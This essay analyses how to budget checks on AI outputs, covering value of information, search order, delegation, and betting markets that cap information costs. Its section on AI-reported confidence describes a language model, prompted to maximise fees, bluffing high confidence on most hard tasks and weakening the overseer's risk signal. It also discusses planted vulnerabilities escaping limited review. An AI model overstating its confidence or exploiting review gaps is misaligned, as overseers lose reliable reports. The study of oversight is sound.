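# Budgeting oversight of AI outputs: how much to check, and when the cost can be bounded

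## The overseer's problem and three meanings of bounded loss

Oversight of an AI system, in its narrowest sense, means deciding whether to accept its output. The overseer may be a programmer reading a code change, an organisation, or a computer system that people already trust. The overseer can base this decision on a check, which is any act that uses time or other resources to reveal, perhaps imperfectly, whether an output is acceptable, such as reading it, running tests, or asking an expert. When outputs arrive faster than they can be checked, the overseer has to choose which ones to check, how thoroughly, and when to stop.

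Economists, statisticians and computer scientists studied versions of this choice long before AI systems wrote code, in work on decisions under uncertainty, betting markets, factory inspection, tax audits and machine learning. Many of their results are guarantees of bounded loss, meaning that a specified kind of loss cannot exceed a known amount. The kind of loss differs between results, and it is easy to mistake a limit on what the overseer spends for a limit on the damage from bad outputs.

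### Why the overseer cannot check everything

"Scalable oversight" is the search for ways to assess the actions of very capable AI systems. Discussions of it often centre on actions too subtle for any human to understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the more central case is one where a human could understand any single action after studying it for long enough, but the AI takes too many actions for each to get that much study. Suppose a team has 400 hours of reviewing time a week and its AI agents take 4,000 actions a week that need review. If the team divides its time evenly, each action gets six minutes. A planted vulnerability that takes two days to find will get through, even though the team has far more than two days of reviewing time in total.

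Shlegeris grants that the distinction between lacking the budget to oversee an action and being unable to oversee it at all disappears when the action is so subtle that overseeing it would use up the whole project's budget. But he expects much of the risk to come from early systems not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would survive the scrutiny of an entire project, and very plausible that it would survive the scrutiny a practical budget per action allows. This is a judgement, and he offers no measurements for it. In the discussion under the post, one reader asked what it could mean to understand an action such as a single left turn by a maze-solving program. The reply was that the reviewer need not know the best answer to a problem, only enough to tell how good the given answer is.

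Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, arrive at a similar place from economics. Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people, and they write it as

*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* · *t* / *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the outcome emerges, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds and a bad venture investment after years, so *t* alone can make one task trivial to verify and another hopeless. Experience helps, because a seasoned reviewer can foresee an outcome without waiting for it. It also costs money: if wages rise more than in proportion to experience, hiring a better expert makes verification dearer. A task is affordably verifiable when *c*<sub>H</sub>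 lies below what the deployer will pay. Where automation is cheap and verification is not, firms still have a reason to deploy, since they keep the gains and pass on much of the harm. Expert time cannot keep pace with machine labour, the three economists conclude, "so rationing and sampling is inevitable."

"Inevitable" relies on the assumption that trustworthy checking remains a human job. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers but distrust them, because a checker that shares the producer's blind spots will miss the same errors. Their objection is to the quality of automated checks, which are already plentiful. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced an automated reviewer that costs $15–25 per review on average and takes about 20 minutes. The company runs it on nearly all its own code changes, and by its count the share of changes that received substantive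 comments rose from 16% to 54%. A human still has to approve each change. So it is perhaps more accurate to say that reliable checks are scarce than to say that checks in general are scarce.

AI agents already produce a large volume of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents on GitHub, the site where much open-source software is developed. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents and 10% only by humans, so a human took part in reviewing roughly one in six of all the pull requests.

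Somebody may have read some of these changes without leaving a trace. In repositories that held both kinds of pull request, 29% of the AI agents' went without review, against 35% of the humans', so neglect of machine-written code doesn't fully explain the missing reviews. In the same repositories, AI changes that did get reviewed were less likely to be reviewed by humans alone (8%, against 25% of reviewed human changes).

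### The quantities

An *output* is any item the overseer must accept or reject, such as a code change, an answer or a proposed action. Five quantities describe the overseer's position.

The *check cost* *c* is the money, or time converted to money, that one check takes. It varies between outputs, and the producer can influence it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners and found them willing to review AI-written changes that came with a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them, which raises *c*.

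The *error probability* *p* is the chance that an unchecked output is faulty. The overseer can often estimate *p* more accurately with a *risk signal*, easily obtained information, such as a confidence score, that helps predict which outputs are faulty.

The *loss* *L* is the harm that follows when the overseer accepts a faulty output. Using a single figure for *L* is a simplification, because most software faults take an afternoon to fix but a few ruin a company.

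The *miss rate* *m* is the probability that a check passes a faulty output. Accepting an output unchecked carries an expected loss of *pL*. If the overseer checks every output and rejects those it finds faulty, the expected loss falls to *mpL* per output received. Checks can also reject sound outputs, which *m* does not measure.

The *budget* is the most that the overseer can spend on checks in a given period. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) limits the total cost of the checks made to at most a fraction β of the cost of checking everything. The same paper scores a checking policy by its hit rate, the share of checks that uncover a fault, but warns that this measure can favour policies that leave their budget unspent. For example, a policy that makes one check and finds one fault scores 100%, however many other faults it misses.

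Oversight is limited by time as well as money. Shlegeris separates throughput, the number of judgements a budget buys, from latency, the delay before each judgement arrives. An overseer with ample throughput may still be too slow if agents sit idle while they wait for approval, or if a harmful action takes effect before the overseer responds.

### On average, with high probability, in the worst case

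Bounds on loss also differ in strength. Suppose each of 2,500 outputs has a 2% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. *On average*, such a batch contains 50 faults. *With high probability*, it contains at most 75, since fewer than one batch in a thousand has more. *In the worst case*, all 2,500 are faulty, which these assumptions allow.

If the faults instead have a common cause, such as a misread instruction that spoils either the whole batch or none of it, and the chance of this is again 2%, the average is still 50 faults. But the ceiling of 75 no longer holds, because one batch in fifty now consists entirely of faults. Common causes are a serious possibility when one model produces every output, so a guarantee that relies on independent faults is doubtful in that case.

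An average guarantee limits the expected loss. A high-probability guarantee keeps the loss below a stated figure except with some small probability δ, fixed beforehand. A worst-case guarantee holds for every sequence of events that the assumptions allow, but those assumptions may be strong (for instance, that the overseer always answers correctly when asked).

Whether an average is good enough depends on the stakes. Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. In his formal version, an AI system makes *T* decisions. Any single decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, and *k* decisions go by before the developers can retrain the system on what they have seen. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what its developers want,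 to at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, this bound on the shortfall per decision shrinks over time. But the bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before anyone can react, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano adds that low stakes per decision do not make a situation safe, because things can deteriorate in many small steps if people cannot tell what the AI is doing.

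When a single error is irreparable, a low average loss is not enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations and can query a mentor to learn what the mentor would do. The standard goal in this area is an average shortfall per round that tends to zero. A total shortfall of √*T* over *T* rounds meets that goal, but it amounts to 100 units after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, which would be unacceptable if each unit were a fatal accident. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe, beyond the risk the mentor would have run, to go to zero.

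### What the ceiling covers

"Bounded loss", or a similar term, can refer to a limit on what the overseer spends on information, on the number of checks it makes, or on the harm caused by unchecked and missed errors. Limiting any one of these does not limit the other two.

Take a publisher that receives AI-written reports, each made up of separate factual claims, and suppose that a bad report contains exactly two false ones. The publisher limits itself to five checks per report, on claims picked at random, and accepts the report if all five hold up. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out what happens as reports get longer. For a report of *n* claims, the chance that five checks miss both false ones is

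(*n* − 5)(*n* − 6) / *n*(*n* − 1).

At 10 claims this comes to 22%, and at 80 claims to 88%, so the chance of publishing a bad report quadruples while the number of checks stays the same. Their simulations assembled artificial reports from a database of fact-checked statements and assumed every check was perfect, so they had to give the same figures. The limit of five checks also doesn't bound the total checking time, since one claim may take a minute to verify and another a month.

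The publisher could hold the harm steady instead. To keep a bad 80-claim report's chance of passing near one in four, it must check 40 claims, and the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the report's length. The checks and the payment for them therefore have no upper limit. The harm is limited only on average, because about one bad report in four still goes out.

The publisher could instead cap what it pays for information. It might set aside a $500 subsidy and let outsiders bet on whether the report contains a false claim. Some betting mechanisms, such as the logarithmic market scoring rule, keep the operator's loss below a preset limit, so the publisher would lose at most $500 on the bets. But well-informed people may not bet, and if none do, any false claims will be published. Somebody also has to establish the truth to settle the bets, and the subsidy doesn't limit the number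 or cost of those checks.

Plaut and colleagues find a similar but harsher trade-off. They prove that, in general, an agent whose query rate falls to zero does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even when the mentor could have avoided catastrophe with certainty. The query rate and the added risk can both go to zero only under further assumptions about the mentor's behaviour and the situations that arise.

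An overseer that insists on a ceiling for harm can also accept less AI work. Catalini and colleagues model this as a limit on deployment. They calculate harm as the amount of AI labour in use, multiplied by the share that nobody can affordably verify and by the degree to which the systems depart from what people intended. If that product must stay below a fixed figure, deployment has to fall when the verifiable share falls. For example, if the unverifiable share doubles from 40% to 80%, the permitted amount of AI labour halves. But the overseer must know the degree of misalignment to apply the rule, and that is largely what the checks were supposed to find out. Penalties for errors found may also reduce the faults that producers send in, which changes *p* itself.

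### The running example

In this invented example, a software company receives 10,000 code changes a week from its AI agents. 100 of them are faulty, but the company does not know which. A risk signal flags 1,000 of the changes, including 80 of the 100 faulty ones. Each check costs $50, which is plausible because that would buy two or three of the automated reviews that Anthropic sells.

| Quantity | Value |
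|---|---|
| Code changes per week | 10,000 |
| Faulty changes | 100 (*p* = 1%) |
| Loss per accepted fault, *L* | $2,000 |
| Cost per check, *c* | $50 |
| Miss rate, *m* | 10% |
| Changes flagged by the risk signal | 1,000, of which 80 are faulty |
| Changes not flagged | 9,000, of which 20 are faulty |

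## Value of information: when one more check is worth its price

A check lowers the expected loss on an output from *pL* to *mpL*, at a price of *c*. It is worth making when

*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > *c*.

The left side is the chance that the output is faulty and the check catches it, multiplied by the harm avoided. In the running example, (1 − *m*)*L* is $1,800, so a $50 check breaks even when *p* is about 2.8%. The check is therefore worth its price for a flagged code change, which has an 8% chance of a fault, but not for the average change (1%) or an unflagged one (20 in 9,000, or 0.22%).

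This version of the rule leaves out the cost of repairing whatever the overseer rejects. If repair costs *r*, catching a fault saves only *L* − *r*, so *p* has to be higher before a check is worth its cost.

### What information is worth

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. The most it should pay is the difference between two expected profits: the profit if the company could set its bid knowing the rival's, and the best it could do without knowing. This difference is the *expected value of perfect information*. *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, which credits the idea to the statisticians Raiffa and Schlaifer, writes it as

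EVPI = E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, θ)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, θ)].

Here θ is the unknown fact (whether the change is faulty), *a* is the action (accept or reject), *u* is the payoff, and E is an average over the possible values of θ. In the first term, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best action. In the second, the decision-maker has to pick one action without knowing θ.

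Real checks make mistakes. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the same kind of difference for a particular imperfect source, such as a survey of a given size or a review with a 10% miss rate. In their tutorial for public health researchers, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, subtract the cost of collecting the data from this value and call the result the expected net benefit of sampling. A study is worth doing if the result is positive. The break-even rule is the same test for a single check:

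| Code change | Chance of a fault | Value of perfect information | Value of the $50 check | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 1% | $20 | $18 | −$32 |
| Flagged | 8% | $160 | $144 | +$94 |
| Not flagged | 0.22% | $4.44 | $4 | −$46 |

The value of perfect information is easy to compute and is the most any check can be worth. For an unflagged change it is $4.44, so even a perfectly accurate reviewer would be worth using only if the review were much cheaper.

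Information has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose that rejecting a sound change wastes $500 of work, a cost the running example otherwise leaves out. An overseer who doesn't check should then reject a change once its chance of a fault passes 20%, where the expected loss from accepting ($400) equals the expected waste from rejecting. A change that is 99% likely to be faulty would still be about 91% likely to be faulty after passing the check, so the overseer would reject it anyway and the check is worthless. With these figures, a $50 check pays only when the chance of a fault is between about 2.8% and 64%.

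### The four policies compared

Dropping the $500 again, the company in the running example could spend its reviewing money in four ways:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Faults accepted | Loss from faults | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 100 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Check everything | $500,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $520,000 |
| Check 1,000 at random | $50,000 | 91 | $182,000 | $232,000 |
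| Check the 1,000 flagged | $50,000 | 28 | $56,000 | $106,000 |

If the company checks nothing, it accepts all 100 faults at $2,000 each. Checking all 10,000 changes catches 90 faults but costs far more than the $180,000 of harm it prevents. A random 1,000 changes contain ten faults on average. Checking them catches nine, which saves $18,000 but costs $50,000, so random checking is worse than no checking, at least if its only purpose is to catch faults. The flagged changes contain 80 faults, and checking them catches 72. The company still accepts 28 faults, including eight that the reviewers missed and 20 that the risk signal didn't flag.

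Without the signal, the company's best policy would be to check nothing. The signal is therefore worth $94,000 a week, the difference between $200,000 and $106,000. Even a much worse signal could justify the checks it prompts, since 1,000 checks break even if the flagged group contains 28 faults. If *L*, the cost of an accepted fault, were more than $25,000, even the unflagged changes would be worth checking at $50 each.

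### Several checks at different prices

An overseer can often choose among several checks on the same output, such as a cheap test and an expensive expert review. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher, called Pandora, faces closed boxes. Box *i* holds an unknown reward *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and opening it costs *c*<sub>*i*</sub>. Pandora can stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

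Weitzman gives every box an index, which he calls its reservation price *z*<sub>*i*</sub>. When opening takes no time, it is the number that solves

*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = E[max(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, 0)].

The index *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and paying to open box *i*. The best policy is to open boxes in order from the highest index to the lowest, and to stop when the best reward in hand exceeds the index of every closed box. Each index depends only on its own box, so Pandora never has to work through all the possible sequences.

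If a box contains a prize *R* with probability *q* and is otherwise empty, its index is *R* − *c*/*q*. Suppose a suspicious code change might have any of three unrelated faults, and finding any one is enough reason to reject it. The total damage would be $2,000 whether the change had one fault or several, so the prize is the $2,000 saved by rejecting it.

| Check | Price | Chance of finding a fault | Index |
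|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | $20 | 10% | $1,800 |
| Specialist review | $150 | 30% | $1,500 |
| Simulated attack | $400 | 15% | −$667 |

The overseer should run the tests first, pay for the specialist if they find nothing, and accept the change if the specialist also finds nothing. The overseer should skip the simulated attack because it costs more than the $300 it is expected to save. Starting with the tests gives an expected net gain of $585, compared with $576 for starting with the specialist. When the checks have equal payoffs, the best order is by chance of success per dollar, highest first.

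A tight budget can change the ranking. If the overseer can afford only one check, it should be the specialist's, even though the tests have the higher index, because the specialist's check has a net gain of $450 and the tests have a net gain of $180. Weitzman himself notes that his rule does not determine which boxes Pandora should open when she may open only some of them.

The rule also favours options with a small chance of a large payoff. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 20%, otherwise nothing. The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha costs less, saves more on average and is less risky. Without the delays that Weitzman includes, the index is 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, and starting with omega yields an average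 of 78 after development costs, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that a searcher who opens the safer box first will go on to open the other one whatever the first contained. Learning alpha's result first therefore doesn't affect whether the firm develops omega, while a success with omega saves the cost of developing alpha.

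An overseer who must choose one of several AI-written designs faces much the same problem, except that the overseer can adopt a design unchecked, whereas Pandora can't take a box she hasn't opened. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies the case where unopened boxes can be taken and finds that both the order of inspection and the point at which to stop can differ from Weitzman's.

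This assumes that the boxes' contents are independent. In the code example, a clean test result would then give no information about what the specialist will find. If all three checks look for the same fault, a clean result on one makes the others less likely to find it, and the indices need recalculating after every check. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should prefer a box whose contents are highly correlated with those of other boxes, because opening it also gives information about them. But he saw little hope of turning this into a simple rule except in the most elementary cases.

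### When a little information is worth nothing

So far each check has been all or nothing. Spreading limited hours across a quick look at every output can be a mistake, as a 1984 result by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz suggests. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Free information can't hurt, so information that is useful at all must bring increasing returns over some range, as *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out.

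The flagged change with an 8% chance of a fault shows how this happens. If rejecting a sound change again wastes $500, the overseer accepts unless the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. A ten-minute skim that judges both faulty and sound changes correctly 60% of the time is worth nothing here. A bad verdict raises the chance of a fault to 11.5% and a good one lowers it to 5.5%, so the overseer accepts either way. The verdict has to be right about 74% of the time before it can affect the decision. If an hour's study is 90% accurate, a bad verdict raises the chance to 44% and leads the overseer to reject the change. That hour is worth $98, whereas spending it on skims of six such changes would be worth nothing.

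Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, describes how, when the number of possible actions is limited, each action is best over a range of beliefs. If the decision-maker starts well inside one of these ranges, information that barely shifts the belief cannot change the action. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition for the result that depends only on the source of information, not on the decision-maker's preferences.

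But "a little information" can mean either a vague hint about every output, like the skim, or a small chance of decisive evidence. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful kind for each amount. The result then reverses, so marginal returns never increase and even a small amount of information always has some value. If the information is the least useful kind, small amounts are worthless from almost any starting belief.

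How the overseer divides a small budget therefore matters. Giving one change in six a full hour of review gives each change a small chance of producing decisive evidence. The $50 check in the running example has some value even at a low catch rate, because it never condemns a sound change and any alarm is conclusive. Its value is proportional to the catch rate, 1 − *m*. But the catch rate may stay near zero until the reviewer has spent enough time, as with the planted vulnerability in Shlegeris's example that takes two days to find.

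### When the checker pays and someone else bears the harm

The break-even rule assumes that whoever pays for the check also suffers the loss. In a workplace these are often different people. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and then verify the result, redoing the task if an error turns up. The worker's gain from verifying with effort *s* is

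(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) · [(*b* + *ℓ*)*p*<sub>w</sub> − *C*<sub>w</sub>] · φ(*s*) − *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*),

where *p*<sub>a</sub> and *p*<sub>w</sub> are the success rates of the AI and the worker, *b* and *ℓ* are what the worker gains from success and loses from failure, *C*<sub>w</sub> is the effort of doing the task by hand, φ(*s*) is the chance of catching an error, and *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*) is the effort of verifying. This is the break-even rule again, with the cost of repair included: the chance of an error, times the net benefit of correcting it, times the catch rate, less the cost of the check.

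In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who are good at spotting errors delegate and verify. Poor verifiers do the task by hand if they are efficient at it, and otherwise delegate and accept the output unchecked. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either all or none, and a tiny difference in skill can abruptly switch a worker from one to the other. Adding a penalty that grows with the intensity of delegation makes the transition gradual, but the broad pattern remains.

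A better AI can make the organisation worse off. In the paper's default setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the organisation, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose the task takes one unit of effort and the worker cannot detect AI errors. By delegating, the worker saves that unit but loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units of expected value, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating reduces the worker's expected value by only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The organisation then loses 1.3 units of expected value and saves 0.3 units of effort. It breaks even only when the AI's success rate reaches about 74%.

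A small gain in verifying skill can also do harm, when it makes a worker confident enough to stop working by hand but not skilled enough to make up for the AI's errors. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much over a wider range of abilities. One remedy in the model is to pay for verification directly, if the organisation can observe it. These results come from a model of rational workers, and the paper's data only illustrate how one might estimate the model's quantities. One clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases had a success rate of 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the time per case fell by about a third. The difference in success is two cases, too few to show that the AI did any harm.

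### When the probability comes from the AI

Every calculation above needs a value for *p*, and the easiest source is often the AI's own statement of how confident it is. If the AI is honest but overconfident, the overseer can compare its past statements with results and adjust. This correction is harder to make if the AI gains from being believed.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a two-round game. In each round, a user has a task worth 1 and can either complete it for certain at a cost of 0.5 or pay an AI agent 0.1 to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports one of these two figures. It is paid whether or not it succeeds, so the user should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and learns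 how well it performs only by delegating.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by a fee-seeking agent is not an equilibrium, meaning it cannot last once both sides act in their own interest. If the user expected every agent to be honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so an agent with a hard task could claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. How much an agent exaggerates depends on how much a failure would damage its reputation and how much it values the next fee.

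A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then took the agent's place in an experiment covering 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee, with 20 trials of each kind of task per combination, or 4,000 in all. The prompt gave the true chance of success, so the model didn't need to estimate it. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks. The prompt also instructed the model to act as a "strategic" agent and maximise its fees. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to such an incentive when it is spelled out, and is weaker evidence about what models do without such instructions.

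A second experiment used multiple-choice mathematics questions, with no stated chance of success. Asked plainly, the model reported an average confidence of 82.2% and got 72.6% right, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. Inside the game the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%, so the error rate roughly doubled, from 13.2% to 26.0%. If a check costs $300 and misses 10% of errors, and an error causes the same $2,000 loss, the check is worth about $238 at the lower error rate and $468 at the higher one. An overseer would therefore run it only at the higher rate.

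A user who understands the incentive can undo only part of the damage. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the reports in the first experiment at face value loses 68% of what they would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% is unrecoverable even for a user who knows exactly how the agent bluffs, because the agent often gives the same report for easy and hard tasks.

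In the running example, suppose the risk signal relied on the AI agents' own reports, and the agents disguised 56% of the 80 faults it would have flagged. This is only an illustration, because the 56% rate comes from a very different setting. About 955 flagged changes would remain, 35 of them faulty, and the weekly cost would rise from $106,000 to about $185,000. The signal would lose nearly all its benefit, and a company that checked only flagged changes might not notice. Random checks, which looked like a waste of money in the four-way comparison, would give the company an estimate of *p* that does not depend on what the AI reports.

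### Best on average, with no ceiling on harm

If the probabilities and losses are right, choosing checks by their value gives the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve with the same information. An overseer who doubts the probabilities can be more cautious. Whitmeyer also considers a decision-maker who holds a range of probabilities and picks the action with the best result under the least favourable one. If the company knew only that between 0.1% and 4% of the unflagged changes were faulty, it would check all 9,000 of them under this approach, at $450,000 a week. This protects the company against a wrong estimate within that range, but not against bad luck in a particular week.

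Suppose the 20 unflagged faults a week are an average, and that in 449 weeks out of 450 there are none, while in the remaining week a common cause spoils all 9,000 unflagged changes. Each unflagged change still has a 0.22% chance of being faulty, and checking only the flagged changes still costs $106,000 a week on average. But in the bad week the company loses $18 million on the unflagged changes alone.

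Under the break-even rule, applied to one change at a time, a check on an unflagged change is worth $4. If the company knew that either all the unflagged changes were faulty or none were, the first check would be worth about $36,000, because finding one fault would justify rejecting the other 8,999 changes as well. Even then, if the changes were faulty, the reviewer would miss the fault one time in ten, and the company would accept the whole batch.

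## How a subsidized market maker caps what information costs

An overseer can also learn about an output by paying someone who knows more, such as the engineer who maintains the surrounding code or the operator of another AI system. But the informant may lie, and the cost may keep growing. A betting market with an automated market maker caps the cost and gives informants some reason to be honest.

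### Trading without a partner

Suppose the company in the running example creates a security that pays $1 if a code change turns out to be faulty and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of a fault at 30% expects to gain by buying at any price below 30 cents or selling at any price above it. If enough people trade, the price reflects what they collectively know, and the overseer can read the price as a probability.

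On such a narrow question, though, perhaps only one person knows anything. Chen and Pennock (2007) describe in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* how thin markets fail because few traders come when few others are there, and anyone who posts an offer gives away information with little chance of a trade. Bets also only move money between traders, so a rational trader should suspect that whoever takes the other side knows more. Economists have proved "no-trade theorems" to this effect.

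An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula. Purchases of the "faulty" security raise its price, and sales lower it. A single informed person can therefore trade with the program and move the price to reflect what they know. The operator expects to lose money to informed traders. This subsidy gives traders as a group something to gain, so the no-trade theorems don't apply.

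### Hanson's rule

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known formula, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, in 2003. By the time of *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, by Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), it was becoming the standard choice for prediction markets. There is one security for each possible outcome, and it pays $1 if that outcome occurs. If traders hold *q*<sub>*i*</sub> shares of security *i*, the cost function is

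*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(*e*<sup>*q*<sub>1</sub>/*b*</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*q*<sub>*n*</sub>/*b*</sup>).

A trader whose order changes the holdings from *q* to *q*′ pays *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The current price of security *i*, which applies to a very small purchase, is

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sup>*q*<sub>*i*</sub>/*b*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*q*<sub>1</sub>/*b*</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*q*<sub>*n*</sub>/*b*</sup>).

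The prices lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do. The operator chooses the liquidity parameter, *b*. With a larger *b*, a trader must buy more shares to move the price by a given amount.

In a market on one code change with *b* = $10 and no shares sold yet, "faulty" and "sound" shares both cost 50 cents. A reviewer who believes the chance of a fault is 80% values each "faulty" share at 80 cents, so they should keep buying until the price reaches that level. That takes 13.86 shares and costs $9.16, or about 66 cents a share. The shares pay $13.86 if the change is faulty, a gain of $4.70, and nothing if it is sound, a loss of $9.16. With an 80% chance of a fault, the average gain is $1.93.

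A trader who makes one trade and cares only about average winnings does best by moving the price to their honest belief. Honesty is harder to guarantee when people can trade repeatedly and plan ahead. Chen and colleagues cite a result that honest trading is still an equilibrium if the traders' private information is independent given the true outcome. Without that condition, a patient trader may do better by misleading the others first and correcting the price later.

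### Why the loss has a ceiling

The ceiling follows from the two formulas. Taking the logarithm of the price and multiplying by *b* gives

*b* ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *C*(*q*).

Suppose outcome *i* occurs. A trader who changed the holdings from *q* to *q*′ receives $1 for each additional share of *i*, having paid *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The trader's profit is therefore

(*q*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) − (*C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*)) = *b* ln *p*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *b* ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *b* ln(*p*′<sub>*i*</sub> / *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

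Only the price the trader found and the price the trader left behind matter. Each trade begins at the price where the last one ended, so when the profits of all the trades are added together, every intermediate price cancels. The total that the market maker loses is

*b* ln(final price / starting price),

where both prices are those of the outcome that occurred. No price can exceed 1, so the loss is at most *b* ln(1 / starting price). If there are *n* outcomes and each starts at 1/*n*, this is *b* ln *n*.

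This worst-case guarantee holds however many trades take place, whatever the traders' motives, and whichever outcome occurs. But it covers only payments to traders, not the cost of the check that must eventually establish the truth.

### Paying for changes of mind

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes a way to pay for information that works even if the true answer is never revealed. A buyer has a yes-or-no question and an informant with plenty of evidence. The buyer can confirm that any piece of evidence is real, but cannot tell what the informant is holding back. Grace proposes paying the informant each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. If the buyer were about to settle on the wrong answer, the informant could earn one more fee by showing the rest of the evidence. An informant who wants as many fees as possible should therefore leave the buyer with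 the answer that the evidence as a whole supports.

The buyer might save money by refusing to admit a change of mind. To address this, Grace proposes that the buyer commit to acting or betting on whatever answer they officially hold when the period ends. The scheme can even handle questions about what the buyer ought to do, which no later event will settle.

The weakness of paying an informant each time the buyer changes their mind is that the bill can be large. Suppose the informant has ten equally strong findings about a code change, five suggesting a fault and five suggesting that it is sound, and the buyer initially thinks a fault is slightly less likely than not. If the informant presents the five bad findings and then the five good ones, the buyer changes their mind twice. If the informant alternates them, starting with a bad one, the buyer does so ten times. At $5 per change, the same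 evidence and the same final answer cost $10 in the first case and $50 in the second. An informant who can split each finding in half and alternate the halves can collect $100.

Evan Hubinger (2020) reports in *AI safety via market making* that Christiano raised an objection of this kind. Christiano had written about Grace's proposal but eventually found it untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would earn the most money by splitting the information into arbitrarily small pieces.

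Paying for the distance a belief moves, instead of for each change of mind, would still reward an informant for moving it back and forth. If a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, it moves 0.4 three times. At $1 per unit of movement, the informant earns $1.20, although the first step alone would have left the buyer with the same belief for $0.40. Under the logarithmic rule, if the proposition is true, the first step earns *b* × 0.588, the second loses that amount and the third earns it again, so the total is *b* × 0.588. If the proposition is false, the informant loses *b* × 1.609 in total. A lone informant gains nothing by splitting up the evidence or changing its order.

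Hubinger accepts that this kind of scheme needs a seller who looks only one step ahead, but calls that "more of a feature than a bug." He argues that other training methods also need models to be short-sighted in some way, and that developers may find it easier to confirm that a model plans for only one step than for only one episode of training. In Hubinger's own proposal, one AI model predicts what a person will believe at the end of a discussion, and another tries to produce the argument that will move the person's belief as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing, and the developers keep the predictor. The post includes no experiments. The proposal uses the person's final belief in place of the truth, and Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the person more than true ones.

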